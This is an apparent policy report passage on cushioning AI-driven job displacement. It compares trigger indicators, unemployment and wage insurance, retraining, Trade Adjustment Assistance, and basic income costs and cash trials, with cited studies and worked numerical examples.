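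One scenario from Dynan and colleagues shows how much a trigger based on unemployment alone could miss. AI gradually raises the unemployment rate by 2 percentage points and lowers the participation rate, the share of adults in the labour force, by 4 points. Starting from the November 2026 figures, these changes would reduce the share of adults with a job from 59.3 to about 54.3 percent. The rise in unemployment alone would reduce it only to 58.1 percent.

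The table compares some candidate indicators for the United States.

| Indicator | When figures appear | How easy it is to distort | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | Monthly, within days | Hard, if the statistical agency is independent | People who stop looking, short hours, pay cuts |
| Participation rate | Monthly, within days | Hard, as above | People still looking for work; falls with ageing too |
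| Underemployment | Monthly, within days | Hard, as above | Full-time workers who have moved to worse-paid jobs |
| Wages compared with prices | Monthly, within weeks | Hard, but average pay can rise if low-paid workers lose their jobs | Everyone without a wage |
| Capital share (income going to owners of capital) | Quarterly, about two months late, with later revisions | Firms can move profits abroad | Who has lost work or income |
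| Layoffs that firms attribute to AI | When firms announce them | Easy | Vacancies that firms never fill |

Layoffs attributed to AI are the worst basis for a trigger, even though they seem like the most direct measure. Firms already have reasons to blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. If workers got better benefits after an AI layoff, employers would have another reason to use the label, and if such layoffs raised a firm's taxes, employers would avoid it.

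Mills uses the share of people aged 25 to 54 who have a job. This is more useful than overall participation because few people in that age group are retired or studying. The share has been around 80 percent for 30 years, apart from the financial crisis and the pandemic. But it leaves out most workers aged 22 to 25, for whom Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the clearest decline. A government worried about entry-level jobs would need a separate indicator for young people.

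Even good data can be late, wrong or missing. In December 2026, officials revised the job totals for September and October down by 78,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). A trigger based on job growth could have acted on the wrong figure, whereas the national unemployment rate changes little after publication. There is no unemployment rate for October 2025 because the government shutdown stopped the survey, so a rule that uses three-month averages has to specify what happens when a month is missing.

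Using several indicators leaves fewer gaps, but it matters how the rule combines them. Mills adds them up, so good news on wages can cancel out bad news on jobs. A rule that fires when any one indicator crosses a threshold avoids this but gives more false alarms. A reasonable compromise is to let any single indicator start small, reversible help and require two before large payments begin.

### The AI Dividend

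The AI Dividend is a proposed direct payment programme that would start automatically "if and when AI meaningfully displaces American workers", according to the policy memo quoted in Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026). Alex Bores, the New York legislator who co-authored the state's AI safety law, proposed it in April 2026 while running for Congress as a Democrat. He compares it to fire insurance, which people buy without expecting their house to burn down.

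In *AI Is Moving Fast*, Bores names three possible triggers: a sustained decline in labour force participation, falling relative pay in the sectors AI affects, or a rapid rise in productivity from AI without matching job growth. When the economy crosses one of these thresholds, money would go to direct payments, training and education, and the public bodies that oversee AI. The money would come from a tax on the use of AI, government stakes in AI companies, and tax changes that make it cheaper to employ people. Bores wants the government to arrange the stakes now, because demanding them would be far harder once the companies are rich.

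The indicators are sensible. Participation and pay would catch much of what the unemployment rate misses, and a productivity trigger could start the programme before many people had lost their jobs. But Bores gives no thresholds, doesn't say how long a change must last to count as "sustained", and includes no rule for ending the programme. The American labour force shrank by 1 million in the year to November 2026, while the participation rate changed little after January. Officials could disagree about whether that was a sustained decline. Bores wants the programme to depend on economic conditions and not on political discretion, but without numbers somebody would have to use discretion.

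Policymakers also have to choose whether the plan pays only when AI is the cause or whenever participation falls. The first option requires officials to prove causation, which economists have not yet managed to do for young workers. The second will sometimes trigger payments because the population is ageing, but that problem is easier to handle, since a rule can adjust for age.

### Economic signals or forecasts of AI ability

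In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend different signals for different policies. Security measures should respond to what AI has been shown to do, because a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists. Help for workers can wait for measurable effects, such as displacement and changes in wages. Sarma and colleagues argue against tying economic policy to progress in AI itself, which some people prefer because it might give an earlier warning. They consider forecasts of AI's economic impact among the least reliable signals available, so a government that paid out on one could spend heavily years too early.

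One objection is that economic signals come too late if change is fast, and Sarma and colleagues accept much of this. Their approach assumes that disruption takes years, and they warn that retraining and moving to new jobs might not be enough if AI quickly automated a wide range of office work. They therefore want governments to prepare their response in advance, including funding for better unemployment insurance and the capacity to retrain people.

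How soon help arrives after the signal depends on how ready the response is. On the fast path, the Sahm rule fires on the figures for month 3, which the government publishes early in month 4. If payments are ready, they can start that month. In 2008, the American tax authority estimated that it needed 60 days to program its systems for stimulus payments. A delay that long would push the start to month 6, when unemployment is 1.8 points higher. A measure that takes 30 months to set up would not reach anybody until month 34.

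This suggests using AI progress to decide when to start cheap preparations that a government can abandon, such as testing a payment system, and economic data to decide when to start the payments. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments reassess their plans when AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or when it automates more than half of AI research.

They are wary of automatic "trip wires", though. AI has passed professional exams and mastered tests that were expected to stay difficult for years, and policy did not change dramatically after any single milestone. Experts also disagree about what each milestone means, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody can foresee. These are good reasons not to tie payments to AI test results. They are weaker objections to a trigger based on unemployment, which governments have measured for decades.

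### Whether lawmakers would pass a trigger in time

At Partnership on AI's July workshop, some groups proposed triggers that would expand unemployment insurance automatically. Others objected that governments have historically built such policies only after a crisis forced them to.

The pandemic supports the objection. In July 2020, more than 150 economists, including Sahm, asked Congress to keep sending cash payments automatically until the economy had recovered to a set point, as Fortune (2020) reported. Congress instead voted on each later round of payments separately. The $600 weekly supplement to unemployment benefits also expired that July, and Congress did not replace it until December, when it approved $300 a week.

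Extended Benefits complicate the objection. Congress created the programme during a recession but made it permanent, and it has applied in every recession since. Legislators can therefore use one crisis to pass a rule for the next, provided somebody has already drafted it. This would work for AI if job losses came in waves, but one very fast wave might leave no time for a second attempt.

Supporters of triggers also think they are easier to pass than a programme that starts spending at once. Mills argues that a conditional tax costs almost nothing to enact today, because nobody pays it unless the crisis comes. Sahm suggests a compromise for lawmakers who do not want to give up control. Congress would set the size of the payments in advance and let officials prepare. When the indicator crossed its threshold, Congress would vote only on whether to send the payments. That would save weeks in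 a sudden crisis but would work poorly in a slow rise in unemployment, because it still relies on a later vote.

Later changes can undermine a law that starts help automatically. According to research cited by Bell and colleagues, several changes almost disabled the extended benefits programme, including one in 1980 that left people on extended benefits out of the insured unemployment rate. An AI trigger could face the same risk during the years when it pays nobody, because the people it is meant to help would not yet know they needed it.

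## Insurance, retraining and job search for displaced workers

Most of the help that a trigger would start already exists in some form. The United States has run unemployment insurance since the 1930s. For sixty years it also ran Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) for workers displaced by imports, which later added a small wage insurance scheme. Economists have studied all of these programmes, but mostly when displaced workers could expect to find another job eventually.

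### Unemployment insurance

American unemployment insurance typically replaces about half of a worker's old wage, up to a cap. The cap matters because many of the jobs most exposed to AI are well-paid office jobs. If a state pays at most $500 a week, someone who earned $1,000 a week gets half of that, but someone who earned $2,500 gets only a fifth.

States set their own unemployment insurance rules, and some are far less generous than others. According to Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, Florida and Arizona replace less than 15 percent of average weekly wages. Florida, Kentucky and North Carolina pay benefits for no more than 12 weeks instead of the usual 26, while Massachusetts pays for up to 30.

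In 2022 the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that almost 75 percent of potentially eligible unemployed people had not applied for benefits, often because the rules confused them or the application was too complicated. Others can't qualify, including most freelancers, gig workers and people who have worked too little in the past year. Longer or larger benefits would not help either group.

More generous benefits can discourage people from looking for work, as critics usually object, but the effect seems to be small. Dynan and colleagues cite research by Marinescu and Skandalis, who found that unemployed people search harder and accept lower pay as their benefits run out. Anthropic's economic policy framework (2026) draws on studies by Chodorow-Reich, Ganong and their co-authors to conclude that extended benefits did little to discourage job search in the 2008 recession or the pandemic,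 and that they helped families keep up essential spending.

The pandemic was an unusually strong test of whether higher unemployment benefits reduce job search. With the $600 weekly supplement, a worker who had earned $800 a week and normally received half of it would have got $1,000, more than the job paid. Large effects on job search should have been easy to see. But many employers had closed and many people were afraid of catching the virus, so the result may not apply in a normal labour market.

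Benefits can also help people find better jobs, because they don't have to take the first one on offer. Equitable Growth reports that after North Carolina cut the amount and duration of its benefits in 2013, workers' wages and the fit between workers and jobs got worse. When jobs are scarce, benefits do less harm by discouraging job search, because somebody else fills the job that a less eager applicant misses. This is one reason economists such as Landais, Michaillat and Saez favour higher benefits when jobs are hard to find.

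Unemployment insurance stops supporting people whose job search outlasts their benefits. The table shows how many laid-off workers would still be out of work when their benefits ended, assuming every worker has the same chance of finding a job each month.

| Chance of finding a job each month | Jobless after 3 months (roughly Florida's limit) | Jobless after 6 months (most states) | Jobless after a year |
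|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 42% | 18% | 3% |
| 10% | 73% | 53% | 28% |
| 5% | 86% | 74% | 54% |

If unemployed workers have a 25 percent chance of finding a job each month, the standard 26 weeks of US unemployment benefits are enough for more than four in five of them. If the chance is 10 percent, more than half run out of benefits. Doubling the duration to a year cuts that share to about 28 percent, but if the chance is 5 percent, more than half still run out. The real figures would be worse, because the chance of being hired usually falls the longer someone is out of work. In the recessions of 2001 and 2007–2009, many people ran out even after Congress had extended benefits, and their incomes and spending then dropped sharply unless they could move to another programme.

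A bill that Senate Democrats introduced in October 2026 would address some of these gaps by setting national minimum standards, covering more kinds of workers and paying benefits for up to 52 weeks when unemployment reaches 8.5 percent (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). Lengthening an existing benefit is the quickest measure available, but it depends on the states' claims systems. Many states took months to put emergency extensions into effect during the pandemic.

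### Wage insurance

Unemployment insurance normally ends when someone takes a new job, even if it pays far less than the old one. Wage insurance starts at that point. From 2009, the main American scheme, part of Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), paid workers aged 50 or over half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years. Someone who went from $50,000 to $40,000 received $5,000 a year. Nobody could receive more than $10,000 in total, and people whose new job paid more than $50,000 got nothing.

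Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, used the scheme's age limit to measure its effect. People who lose their jobs just before and just after turning 50 should be very similar, so a jump in later earnings at that age probably comes from the scheme. Because disability insurance also becomes easier to get at 50, which draws some people out of work, Hyman, Kovak and Leive subtracted the change at age 50 among workers at firms whose TAA applications the government had rejected. Their data covered 76,500 workers at about 1,000 firms.

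In the first two years after losing their jobs, workers eligible for wage insurance were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to be employed. Their average time to find a new job fell from about 18 months to 15. Over four years, not counting the insurance payments, they earned $18,260 more than workers slightly too young to qualify, who earned $68,630 on average. About two-thirds of the gain came from being employed more often.

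In theory, wage insurance could push people into worse jobs, since the government makes up part of the lost pay. Hyman and colleagues found no sign of this in workers' pay, the size or age of their new employers, or how long they stayed. One possible reason is that employers offer lower wages to people who have been out of work longer. Workers with wage insurance may have accepted lower offers than they otherwise would have, but they returned to work before their prospects got much worse.

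They also estimate that the scheme paid for itself. The payments cost about $2,970 per eligible worker, and administration cost another $149. The government gained $10,818, slightly more than half of it from lower spending on unemployment benefits and the rest from extra tax. It would still have gained more than it spent if every eligible worker had received the average payment of $5,600.

This result depends on the scheme being small. Fewer than 0.3 percent of new unemployment claimants were eligible, so the scheme hardly affected anyone else's chance of a job. Under a national scheme, some recipients would take jobs that other unemployed people would have got, and the government would pay benefits to those other people for longer. On the study's figures, wage insurance would stop paying for itself if other jobseekers lost more than about 70 percent of the employment that recipients gained.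 Employers might also offer lower wages if they knew the government would cover half of the cut.

Results outside the United States are weaker. A Canadian trial in five cities offered displaced workers 75 percent of the difference between their old and new pay for two years, which is more generous than the American scheme, but the effects were modest. Participants had to find a full-time job within 26 weeks, and many couldn't. A German scheme for workers aged 50 or over paid half of the difference in the first year and 30 percent in the second, but they had to apply before starting the new job. When researchers told people about the scheme, awareness rose but use increased only slightly.

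Hyman and colleagues think these rules explain much of the gap. That is plausible, because the American pilot before 2009 also had a 26-week deadline and few people received payments. More than 30 percent of the eligible American workers who found a new job took longer than 26 weeks. Still, the strong results come from one programme and describe people who lost their jobs at about 50, so nobody knows whether a 30-year-old would respond the same way.

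The American rules would also exclude many people whom AI might displace. A software developer whose pay fell from $130,000 to $70,000 would get nothing because the new salary is above the income ceiling. A new law could raise that ceiling, but it could not help a graduate who has never had a job and so has no old wage to insure. Designing the scheme also takes time. Congress created the pilot in 2002 and did not replace it with a version that people used until 2009. Even a generous, well-designed scheme pays nothing to someone who cannot find any job, so it fails when vacancies are scarce.

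Wage insurance can also seem unfair. Dynan and colleagues point out that two people with the same job and pay could be treated differently because one used to earn more. They suggest the difference would be easier to defend if workers paid for the coverage through a tax, as with other insurance.

### Retraining and job search

Training is a popular answer to displacement, but US public spending on training and employment services, as a share of GDP, is less than a fifth of the average for advanced economies. One reason may be doubt about whether training works. Katz and colleagues, quoted by Dynan and colleagues, describe a "mixed record" for government programmes, with few cases of large and lasting gains in earnings. Card, Kluve and Weber reviewed evaluations of job programmes and found weaker results for older workers.

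Help with job search is cheaper and faster, and existing job centres can provide it within weeks. The research firm Mathematica evaluated services under the Workforce Investment Act, the main federal training law of the 2000s. According to Anthropic, that evaluation suggests that intensive career counselling and job search assistance raise earnings modestly. Trials of online job recommendation systems in several countries also found modest effects on re-employment. These services help people find vacancies they would have missed, so they can do little when there are few vacancies.

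Training through sector programmes does much better. These programmes work with employers to train people for a particular industry that is hiring locally. They screen applicants, teach technical and social skills, and help with problems such as transport. Katz and colleagues studied several, including WorkAdvance, and found large and lasting gains in earnings.

These results may not fully apply to people displaced by AI. The programmes chose applicants who seemed likely to succeed, and most were low-wage workers moving into better jobs. A displaced bookkeeper might have to train for a job that pays less than the old one. The courses are also expensive and depend on strong demand for workers in some part of the local economy. A programme that trains 200 people for hospital jobs can succeed in a city with 500 vacancies but fail if it expands to 5,000 people.

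The evidence on retraining for workers displaced by trade is mixed too. A 2012 Mathematica study of Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) compared participants with other unemployed people for four years. By the end, participants had almost caught up in employment and earnings, but they had lost so much income while training that the programme had a net cost to society of $53,802 per person. By contrast, Hyman (2018) found that retrained workers gave up about $10,000 in income during the course but earned $50,000 more over ten years.

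The four-year period explains part of the difference, since the benefits of training take time to build. The period also included the Great Recession, when even well-trained people struggled to find jobs. Hyman's comparison is also more convincing. Some government investigators approved TAA applications much more readily than others, so Hyman could compare similar workers whose cases went to strict or lenient investigators. Mathematica compared participants with people who had not joined, and the two groups may have differed in unmeasured ways.

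Hyman's figures give a rough idea of how long a new occupation has to last. Spread evenly, the $50,000 gain is $5,000 a year, so a worker needs about two years in the new job to recover the $10,000. The gains were larger at first, so the real time may be shorter. If the course takes two years, the worker is betting that the new occupation will still need people about four years after the course begins. That bet seems reasonable if AI takes over one occupation at a time, but much less so if it improves at most office tasks every year.

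Programme capacity also matters. In the invented occupation of a million people, retraining fell behind when demand for workers dropped by more than 7 percent a year, even though every course worked. To add places, governments need teachers and need to know which jobs to train people for. Shorter courses would reduce the risks of falling behind and of teaching for the wrong jobs, because people could start work sooner and retrain again if necessary.

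### What went wrong with Trade Adjustment Assistance

The main problem with Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) was that it reached few of the workers it was meant to help. Congress created it in 1962 while lowering tariffs, and workers had to show that imports had cost them their jobs. According to *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (Leibenluft, 2026), the government then received 26 applications in more than six years and approved none.

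Congress loosened the rules for Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) in 1974, and the programme grew quickly. Then the Reagan administration took a stricter approach, and the approval rate fell from 81 percent in 1980 to below 15 percent in the next two years. The programme was also too small for the job losses from the China shock, which economists estimate eliminated as many as 2 million American jobs in the early to mid-2000s. From 2004 to 2006, TAA covered about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year started training. Even approved workers often waited months or years for help.

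Dynan and colleagues cite research by Autor and colleagues, who found that employment in the places most exposed to Chinese imports generally returned to its earlier level, but almost entirely because new people took the jobs. The damage was permanent for most of the displaced workers.

TAA cost little overall only because it served few people. In 2021 it spent $441 million on 21,286 participants, or about $20,700 each. Congress let the programme lapse in 2022. Its funding had been uncertain for most of its existence. In the 1980s, for example, states had to apply for administrative money every year, so they could not hire permanent staff to advise workers. A programme for people displaced by AI could have the same problem if Congress had to renew it every few years.

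### Should help depend on AI being the cause?

Several proposals would revive Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) for workers displaced by technology. The Century Foundation, a think tank, called TAA a ready-made model because it combined retraining with income support, advice, health coverage and wage insurance. Curnin, Heintze and Johnson (2021) proposed extending it to workers displaced by AI and robotics.

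The economist Gimbel argues in The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* that governments should improve unemployment insurance rather than create programs for workers displaced by AI, because nobody knows whom AI will displace. Unemployment insurance helps people regardless of why they lost their jobs. About a decade ago, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton suggested that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would replace them. Radiology jobs are now more popular than ever. If Congress had created a subsidy for displaced radiologists, it would have gone to people who didn't need it.

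A second argument against targeting is that officials would have to prove that AI caused each layoff. This was hard even with imports. TAA investigators could demand confidential company records but still needed considerable judgement to separate the effects of trade from those of technology. Hyman's study depended on different investigators reaching different decisions about similar cases. AI's effect would be harder to isolate, because the same company may be automating, losing sales and correcting earlier overhiring at once.

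Targeting can also be unfair. Leibenluft points out that it could give much more help to someone who loses a well-paid job because of AI than to a low-wage worker who loses their job for another reason. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* adds that a separate AI programme would need its own eligibility rules, and that getting Congress to renew it could be difficult.

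There is still a case for giving some workers extra help. Someone whose whole occupation is shrinking can't simply move to another employer, and 26 weeks may not be enough to learn a different job. Dynan and colleagues cite Manning and Aguirre (2026), who estimate that workers highly exposed to AI are on average better able than others to change jobs, but that millions of them would struggle, many in clerical work. Giving every unemployed person two years of training and income support would cost far more than helping only those who would struggle, and many recipients would not need it.

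Targeted help may also reduce political opposition to change. Leibenluft describes research by Kim and Pelc, who found that counties where more TAA applications had succeeded were less likely to ask for protection from imports. Rejected applications had no such effect. A programme that rejects most applicants may therefore gain little political support.

Governments can target need without asking what caused it. Dynan and colleagues suggest limiting wage insurance to people who lost their jobs in mass layoffs, worked in a declining occupation or had to accept a large pay cut. Pay cuts are the easiest to check because they show up in tax and payroll records. But Horwitz and Moller's *AI Disruption Plan* (2026) would give wage insurance to older workers who take a lower-paid job "due to AI disruption", which raises the problem of proving that AI was the cause.

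It probably makes sense to improve unemployment insurance for everyone first, then add wage insurance for large losses and training for people in shrinking occupations. Leibenluft also wants extra help mainly to supplement a universal programme. This approach would work even if AI displaced few people. It would cost more than a narrow AI programme, but narrow targeting saves less than it appears to if the people in need never get through the application process.

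Solon and Gramm reject both approaches, arguing that past programmes did little for workers and raised costs for everyone else. Their criticism fits TAA as most displaced workers experienced it, but fits wage insurance and sector training less well, since the people who received that help generally benefited.

### When there are too few jobs

These measures can all help some workers get jobs at the expense of others, and most trials cannot detect this. A trial compares people who received help with similar people who did not. If the first group finds more jobs, the measure appears to have worked, even if those jobs would otherwise have gone to people in the second group.

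Suppose 100 bookkeepers lose their jobs and there are 60 vacancies that any of them could fill. The government trains 30, and employers hire all of them first. The other 70 compete for the remaining 30 jobs, so 43 percent of them find work. A trial comparing the two groups would suggest that training raised employment by 57 percentage points. But 60 people would have found jobs without it, so total employment has not changed. Training adds jobs only if some vacancies would have stayed empty because nobody had the skills.

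Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013) ran a large experiment in France that gave young graduates job placement help and varied how many jobseekers received it in each area. Those who got help gained partly at the expense of those who did not, especially where the labour market was weak.

By contrast, Hyman and colleagues found that wage insurance had similar effects in American counties with high and low unemployment. But in the period they studied, about 80 percent of workers slightly too young for the scheme found a new job within four years, and eligibility did not change that share. Wage insurance helped people return to work sooner, which is valuable in a temporary shock. These results give no reason to expect that it would help more people find work if job scarcity were lasting.

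Unemployment insurance is the only one of these measures that helps people while they have no job, so governments could respond to a lasting shortage of jobs by removing its time limit. One reader of Gimbel's article said that people who had been laid off would then receive an income for life, while those who had resigned or had graduated just before the jobs disappeared would receive nothing. Removing those eligibility conditions as well would turn unemployment insurance into something close to a basic income.

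According to Anthropic's framework, some measures that work well in a temporary shock could make a lasting one worse, because they tie people's income more closely to having a job. Wage insurance is the clearest example, since it pays only people who find work.

Governments could watch for when these measures stop working. Unemployment offices know how many people run out of benefits, and training programmes can record how many graduates find work in the occupation they trained for. If more people run out of benefits while fewer newly trained workers are hired, longer courses are unlikely to help. One bad year could be an ordinary recession, but if both figures keep getting worse after company sales have recovered, the problem is probably a shortage of jobs.

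## Income support that does not depend on a job

The United States offers working-age adults little support that does not depend on having a job or looking for one. Even food stamps normally require adults without disabilities to work or look for work, as the labour economist Ioana Marinescu points out in Fradkin and Benzell's podcast interview *Ioana Marinescu on Insuring Workers* (2026).

Supporters of a basic income want to fill that gap, and not all of them base their case on AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Deadline for Basic Income* (2026), from BIEN, an international network of supporters, argues that the strongest case has never depended on predicting that paid work would vanish. It adds that AI is increasingly changing jobs faster than existing welfare states can handle.

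### Three ways to pay people

A universal basic income is a regular payment of the same amount to everybody. A negative income tax also guarantees everybody a minimum, but the payment shrinks as a person earns more. A guaranteed income, as most American pilots have tested it, is a regular payment to poorer households with no rules about work or spending.

Suppose a bookkeeper who lives alone has lost a full-time job and now earns $16,000 a year from part-time work. Suppose also that each scheme pays at most $12,000 a year. The negative income tax payment falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned, and the guaranteed income goes only to people who earn less than $37,000.

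| Yearly payment | No earnings | Earns $16,000 | Earns $60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income | $12,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| Negative income tax | $12,000 | $4,000 | $0 |
| Guaranteed income | $12,000 | $12,000 | $0 |

The bookkeeper ends up with $28,000 under the basic income and $20,000 under the negative income tax. But if the government pays for the basic income with a 50 percent tax on earnings, the bookkeeper pays $8,000 in tax and also ends up with $20,000. Economists can therefore treat a basic income as the starting point of a negative income tax, as *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Jones and Marinescu, 2022) does.

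The guaranteed income in this example has a cliff. If the bookkeeper's pay rose from $36,000 to $38,000, the payment would stop and total income would fall from $48,000 to $38,000. A real scheme would probably phase the payment out, which would make it more like a negative income tax.

The schemes also differ in how quickly they respond to a layoff. Somebody who earned $60,000 last year and lost their job in March still has a high income on their latest tax return, so a negative income tax that relies on tax returns would pay them nothing for months. A basic income would arrive anyway, and the tax system can later collect it back from people who did not need it.

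### Gross cost and net cost

Paying every American $15,000 a year would cost more than $5 trillion, according to Dynan and colleagues. That is nearly as much as the federal government now spends on everything except defence and interest. Even so, $15,000 is slightly below the poverty line for a single person.

The $5 trillion is the gross cost, which includes money the government pays people and then collects back from them in tax. The net cost is the amount that moves from people who pay more than they receive to people who receive more than they pay. In a hypothetical group of ten adults, two earn nothing, and the others earn $20,000, $30,000, $40,000, $50,000, $60,000, $80,000, $120,000 and $200,000. Paying each of them $15,000 would cost $150,000, which a 25 percent tax on their total earnings of $600,000 would cover. The person earning $60,000 would pay $15,000 in tax and receive $15,000.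 The three who earn more would pay $55,000 more than they receive, so the net cost would be $55,000, a little over a third of the gross cost.

Net cost better measures how much some people give up for others, but gross cost determines the tax rate. Everyone in the example pays an extra 25 cents in tax on each dollar they earn, and some may work less as a result.

The payment also becomes harder to fund when AI takes jobs. If the three people who earned $50,000, $60,000 and $80,000 all lose their jobs, total earnings fall to $410,000, the tax rate has to rise to almost 37 percent, and the net cost rises to about $87,000. An online essay, *Universal basic income isn't always AGI-proof*, argues that a payment meant to replace wages costs more than current proposals assume and that a tax on wages cannot sustain it. The money would have to come largely from the owners of capital.

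Some basic income plans would save money by abolishing existing benefits. Dynan and colleagues cite Hoynes and Rothstein, who concluded that a basic income would send a much larger share of the money to childless, non-disabled adults below retirement age than current programmes do, and more to middle-income households than to poor ones. Replacing existing benefits with a basic income would therefore leave many of the poorest people worse off unless total spending rose a great deal.

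A payment of $50 a month is one twenty-fifth of $15,000 a year, so it would cost a little over $200 billion a year gross, more than 450 times what Trade Adjustment Assistance spent in 2021. The same money would provide about $30,000 for each of the roughly 6.8 million Americans who were unemployed in November 2026.

### What the cash trials found

The most detailed American evidence comes from *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024; results revised January 2026). Two non-profit organisations in Texas and Illinois paid 1,000 people $1,000 a month for three years from November 2020, and paid a comparison group of 2,000 people $50 a month. Participants were assigned to the two groups at random. They were aged 21 to 40 and had household incomes of up to three times the poverty line. Their household income averaged about $29,900 a year, so the larger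 payment raised it by about 40 percent.

Not counting the payments, recipients' own income was about $1,800 a year lower than the comparison group's. They were 4.1 percentage points less likely to have a job and worked one to two hours a week less. Partners cut their hours by about as much. For each dollar a household received, its other income fell by about 28 cents. Recipients spent most of the extra time on leisure. They did not find better jobs, even though they could afford to search for longer. Their well-being improved only in the first year.

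Employment results from other pilots look more favourable. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), a working paper from the American Enterprise Institute, counts at least 122 American pilots between 2017 and 2025. In the 30 that used random assignment and published employment results, the payments raised the share of people with a job by an average of 0.8 percentage points. *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026), a memo from the Economic Security Project, which campaigns for guaranteed income, reports that full-time work rose substantially in nearly 60 percent of programmes.

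The two-state trial deserves more weight. The 122 pilots paid an average of about $12,000 per recipient, a third of what the two-state trial paid, and small sums give people less reason to change how much they work. A rise in full-time work is also weak evidence without a comparison group, because many pilots ran while employment was recovering from the pandemic. Still, the loss that Vivalt and colleagues found is moderate, at about 5 percent of recipients' income, and most recipients kept working.

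Trials that pay a few hundred or a few thousand people cannot show what happens when everybody in an area gets the money and spends it in local shops. Alaska offers some evidence, because since 1982 the state has paid nearly every resident, children included, a yearly dividend from a fund built up with oil revenue. The dividend has usually been above $1,000 since 1996. Jones and Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states that resembled it before the payments began. They found no effect on the share of people with jobs, but the share in part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points.

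Research on lottery winners suggests that the extra income alone should have lowered the share of Alaskans with jobs by about 1.7 percentage points. Jones and Marinescu think recipients' spending created enough jobs to make up for the loss. Their evidence is indirect. Employment held up better in businesses that serve local customers than in those that sell outside the state, which gain little from Alaskans' spending.

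The largest trial of a basic income is in Kenya, where the charity GiveDirectly pays whole villages. J-PAL's *The Effects of a Universal Basic Income during the Covid-19 Pandemic* describes how researchers randomly divided 295 villages into four groups. In 44 villages, every adult gets about $0.75 a day for 12 years, enough for the most basic needs. In 80 villages, adults got the same amount for two years, and in 71, households got the two-year sum all at once. The remaining 100 got nothing.

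Banerjee, Faye and colleagues (2023) surveyed the villages after roughly two years for *Universal Basic Income*. Where people expected 12 years of payments, they worked the same total hours but had shifted from farm wage labour to working for themselves. These villages had 25 percent more non-farm businesses than villages without payments. The two-year payments had smaller effects on business, although both groups had received about the same amount by then. How long people expect the money to last seems to affect what they do with it, so a temporary emergency payment might lead fewer people to start a business than a permanent one would. This may not hold in rich countries, since Vivalt and colleagues found that recipients were more interested in starting businesses but did not start more of them.

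### What the trials cannot show about scarce jobs

None of these places was permanently short of jobs. During the American trial, pay for low-wage workers was rising quickly, so people who stopped working mostly gave up jobs they could have had. If jobs were scarce, other people would take the jobs they left, as happens when unemployment benefits lead some people to search less. Dynan and colleagues accept that policymakers may not worry much in that case if people become less willing to work. The objection that a basic income discourages work therefore weakens as AI makes jobs scarcer.

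The trials provide less evidence about other risks of a large payment. Donors or an oil fund provided the money, so nobody had to pay higher taxes for it. A national scheme would take money from some people to give to others, so the boost to spending that Jones and Marinescu describe would probably be smaller. Banerjee and colleagues could not detect a rise in consumer prices, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule one out. The American payments also came on top of wages, and nobody has tested a payment that has to replace wages for millions of people at once.

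Even so, the alternatives to a basic income may be worse if wages collapse. Korinek argues that a basic income would be necessary to avoid mass misery after a large fall in wages, whether people received it as a benefit or as income from widely shared capital.

### Money without a purpose

Cash does not replace the routine, company and sense of usefulness that many people get from work. Dynan and colleagues describe a survey that asked 12,000 Americans to imagine a future in which robots do almost any job better and more cheaply than people. Two-thirds thought it would be mostly bad because people need jobs for purpose and dignity. Asked how people should get an income in that future, 39 percent chose a guaranteed public job and 31 percent chose a monthly payment to every adult. In an experiment in a refugee camp, employment improved people's well-being more than cash alone did, and two-thirds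 of those employed were willing to keep working for a while without pay.

A basic income doesn't stop anyone from working. Korinek expects that some people would still work for its own sake, and sees a case for governments to encourage this where work brings social connections or political stability. This is less reassuring if there are no jobs to take. A stronger reason for reassurance is that some of the harm from joblessness comes from social expectations, which can change. Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb found that long-term unemployed Germans became much more satisfied with life when they retired, whereas people who retired from a job did not. The long-term unemployed already had no work, so the main change was that nobody expected them to have any. Society might come to see other adults without jobs in the same way, but probably not in the few years that a fast change would allow. Public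 jobs could help in the meantime, though they take time to organise.

### A small payment that can grow

One proposal is to start with a small universal payment and raise it if jobs become scarce. Marinescu (2025), in *Resilient by Design*, calls such a payment a "scalable pathway toward higher unconditional income support" and pairs it with separate help for displaced workers. The advantage is that the government would already have a list of recipients and a way to pay them.

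The two-state trial happens to show, on a small scale, that reaching people can take far longer than raising their payments. Its organisers first enrolled all 3,000 participants at $50 a month, collected their bank details and opened online accounts for the 348 who had none. Enrolment took a year, partly by design. Within about a month of its end in October 2020, the organisers had raised the monthly payment to $1,000 for 1,000 participants.

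A national government would also need permission to spend the money. In 2020, Congress took five months to replace the expired supplement to unemployment benefits. If unemployment were rising by 0.3 percentage points a month, another 2.6 million people would be out of work after five months. So a small payment speeds up the response only if the law that creates it also specifies when and by how much it rises.

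Lawmakers may hesitate to write such a law because raising the payment from $50 to $500 a month would cost about $1 trillion every six months. They might accept a rule that raises the payment automatically for six months and then requires a vote to continue the increase. Families would get help while Congress debated, and the cost of a false alarm would be limited.

If AI progress turns out to be slow, a payment of $50 a month is a poor use of money. It gives a bookkeeper who has lost a $50,000 salary the same $600 a year as people who have lost nothing. The Economic Security Project's *Right on Time* (2026), which draws on more than 250 American pilots, concludes that cash does the most good at moments of transition, such as the arrival of a child or a serious illness. That supports giving more to people who have just lost a job and less to everybody else.

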